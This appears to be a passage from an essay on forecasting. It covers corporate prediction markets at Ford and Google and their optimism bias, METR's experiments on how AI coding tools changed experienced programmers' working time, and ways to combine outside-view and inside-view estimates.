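The last column covers only the markets where the researchers could construct an expert forecast. It compares squared errors, which makes the markets' advantage over the experts look larger than it was. At Ford, the market's typical error was about 14% smaller than the expert's.

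The comparison at Ford is the most demanding, because the company had long paid specialists to forecast weekly car sales. At Google and the third firm, the experts had mostly just divided the possible outcomes into ranges they considered equally likely, and they may not have put much effort into it. The Ford comparison is also the least certain, because it covers six vehicle lines over 13 weeks and a difference as large as the one found would arise by chance about one time in ten. Ford's expert knew something the traders did not, since the combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the market's a weight of 0.67 and the expert's a weight of 0.38.

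#### Optimism at Google

Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on schedule, which was the kind of outcome employees controlled most. The estimates in the 2013 draft imply that when traders gave a project a 50% chance of finishing on time, the real chance was about 25%. That figure comes from 38 markets, so the real chance could plausibly have been between 12% and 39%. Forecasts of demand for Google's products had no clear optimistic bias, and traders were slightly too pessimistic about outside news.

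People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on good news about it. They may have wanted to impress management, or they may have believed what they were betting on. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found some evidence of real belief. The day after Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of contracts on good outcomes were three to four percentage points higher, though the effect soon disappeared. Employees who were only trying to impress management would have had little reason to bet more optimistically after the share price rose.

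In Google's internal prediction markets, experienced software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. They knew how Google worked but usually had no stake in the project being forecast. The markets' optimistic bias faded over two and a half years, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones stopped trading.

Ford's employees made a similar mistake about customers. They bet on whether proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest enough people in focus groups. The draft's estimates imply that features priced at 50% succeeded only about a quarter of the time. The result comes from 48 features and about two weeks of trading, which gave the employees little chance to learn from their mistakes.

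#### Anonymous forecasts as a correction

An AI company could ask its employees for anonymous forecasts of the same events that its leaders predict in public. For example, employees could estimate the chance that AI will write 90% of the company's merged code by a given date. Anonymity gives them less reason to please their managers, and the company can still reward accuracy by paying through coded accounts. The forecasts would be most useful for predicting delays and technical problems, which many employees see before the leaders do.

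Google's experience suggests that such forecasts can change decisions. A senior executive told a company meeting that Google had failed for six quarters to fill an important post, and that traders had predicted the failure. Management then changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. This is only one case, and Google might have filled the post anyway.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz, however, know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it predicted trouble with a project. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate prediction markets as mixed. Companies also have legitimate reasons for caution. Google kept the goals most likely to affect its share price, such as advertising revenue, out of its markets, partly because the market prices could have become inside information. Anthropic would face the same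 problem now that investors trade its shares.

Anonymity also cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. Most of OpenAI's staff guessed far too few users for ChatGPT, and they were probably sincere. Averaging their guesses anonymously would still have left the company unprepared for a million people. Anonymity would not have helped with Google's schedules either if its employees really believed in them. In that case, management would do better to keep a record of past forecasts and lower the next ones accordingly.

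### Programmers and AI tools

People can misjudge even work that they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

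| Source | Change in working time when AI was allowed | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning specialists | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers were less wrong than the specialists, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. But they still thought AI would speed them up when it slowed them down, and weeks of experience with the tools barely changed their minds. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice, so a programmer who finished in two hours with AI never learned how long she would have taken without it. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

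Their forecasts were still useful for telling long tasks from short ones. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. A manager can use this by taking the general level from past results and the differences between tasks from the programmer. Let *M* be how long similar tasks have taken on average, *F* her forecast for the new task, *A* her average past forecast and *r* the correlation between her forecasts and the results. If forecasts and results vary by about the same amount, the best estimate is

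*M* + *r* × (*F* − *A*).

Suppose a programmer's past forecasts averaged 1.5 hours, the tasks took an average of two hours, and the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64. If she forecasts five hours for a new task, her manager should plan for 4.2. If she forecasts one hour, he should plan for 1.7. The two-hour average is the outside view, and her forecast for the new task is the inside view, which moves the estimate up or down from that average. If the correlation were zero, he should plan for two hours whatever she forecast.

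The slowdown applies to a small group of programmers using early-2025 tools on large, demanding projects they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slows down programmers in general. They expected more reliable tools could soon speed up even this group.

METR (2026) published an update in February after testing tools from late 2025. Programmers who had returned from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The returning programmers' original forecast of 24% less time is well inside their new interval, so it may have been roughly right but about a year too early.

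The new figures probably understate the benefit. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that 57 programmers did more than 800 tasks, but 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI saves 18% of the time on the tasks in the experiment and 60% on those held back, which would take up a quarter of all working time without AI. The true saving is then about 29%. According to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR said that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for how much.

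People who prefer working with AI are becoming harder to study in a fair experiment, so researchers depend more on self-reports. In the 2025 experiment, the programmers' later estimates overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, the fourfold speed-up they reported would really be about 2.7-fold. This is only a rough illustration, because the error may be larger or smaller with better tools and different work.

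### Cases without a good comparison class

Defenders of the inside view can reply that a truly new situation has no past cases similar enough to learn from. Anthropic's growth gives this argument some support. Few companies have grown as fast, and a forecaster who started from ordinary software companies would have predicted far too little revenue. Anthropic's own team made a similar mistake when it kept expecting growth to slow.

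METR's experiment also shows the risk of forecasting from earlier studies. Before it began, two other experiments had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 56% and 21%. The average of those results, 38.5%, is almost exactly what the economists and machine learning specialists predicted for METR's experiment. Becker and colleagues do not say that the specialists used those studies, but anyone who had would have been badly misled. The earlier tasks were artificial and needed little knowledge of an existing project. In one study, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in AI models' training data.

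But a weak outside view does not make the inside view reliable. The programmers in METR's experiment reasoned from their own tasks and were wrong too. When two comparison classes are plausible, a forecaster can combine them, as she could with the rival doubling times for AI progress. For example, one class might imply that a company's revenue will grow threefold next year and another that it will grow tenfold, each with an 80% interval from half to double its estimate. If she considers the classes equally suitable, her combined median is about 5.5-fold and her 80% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 16-fold.

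She can also divide a new event into parts, some of which have a history. Nobody has built a fully automated AI researcher, but companies have built many data centres, hired many outside auditors and introduced many new tools to their staff. She can use records of those projects to estimate how long the familiar parts will take. For the new part, the people building the system probably know most, so she should start from their estimate but widen their interval, perhaps by as much as the finance chiefs' intervals needed to be widened.
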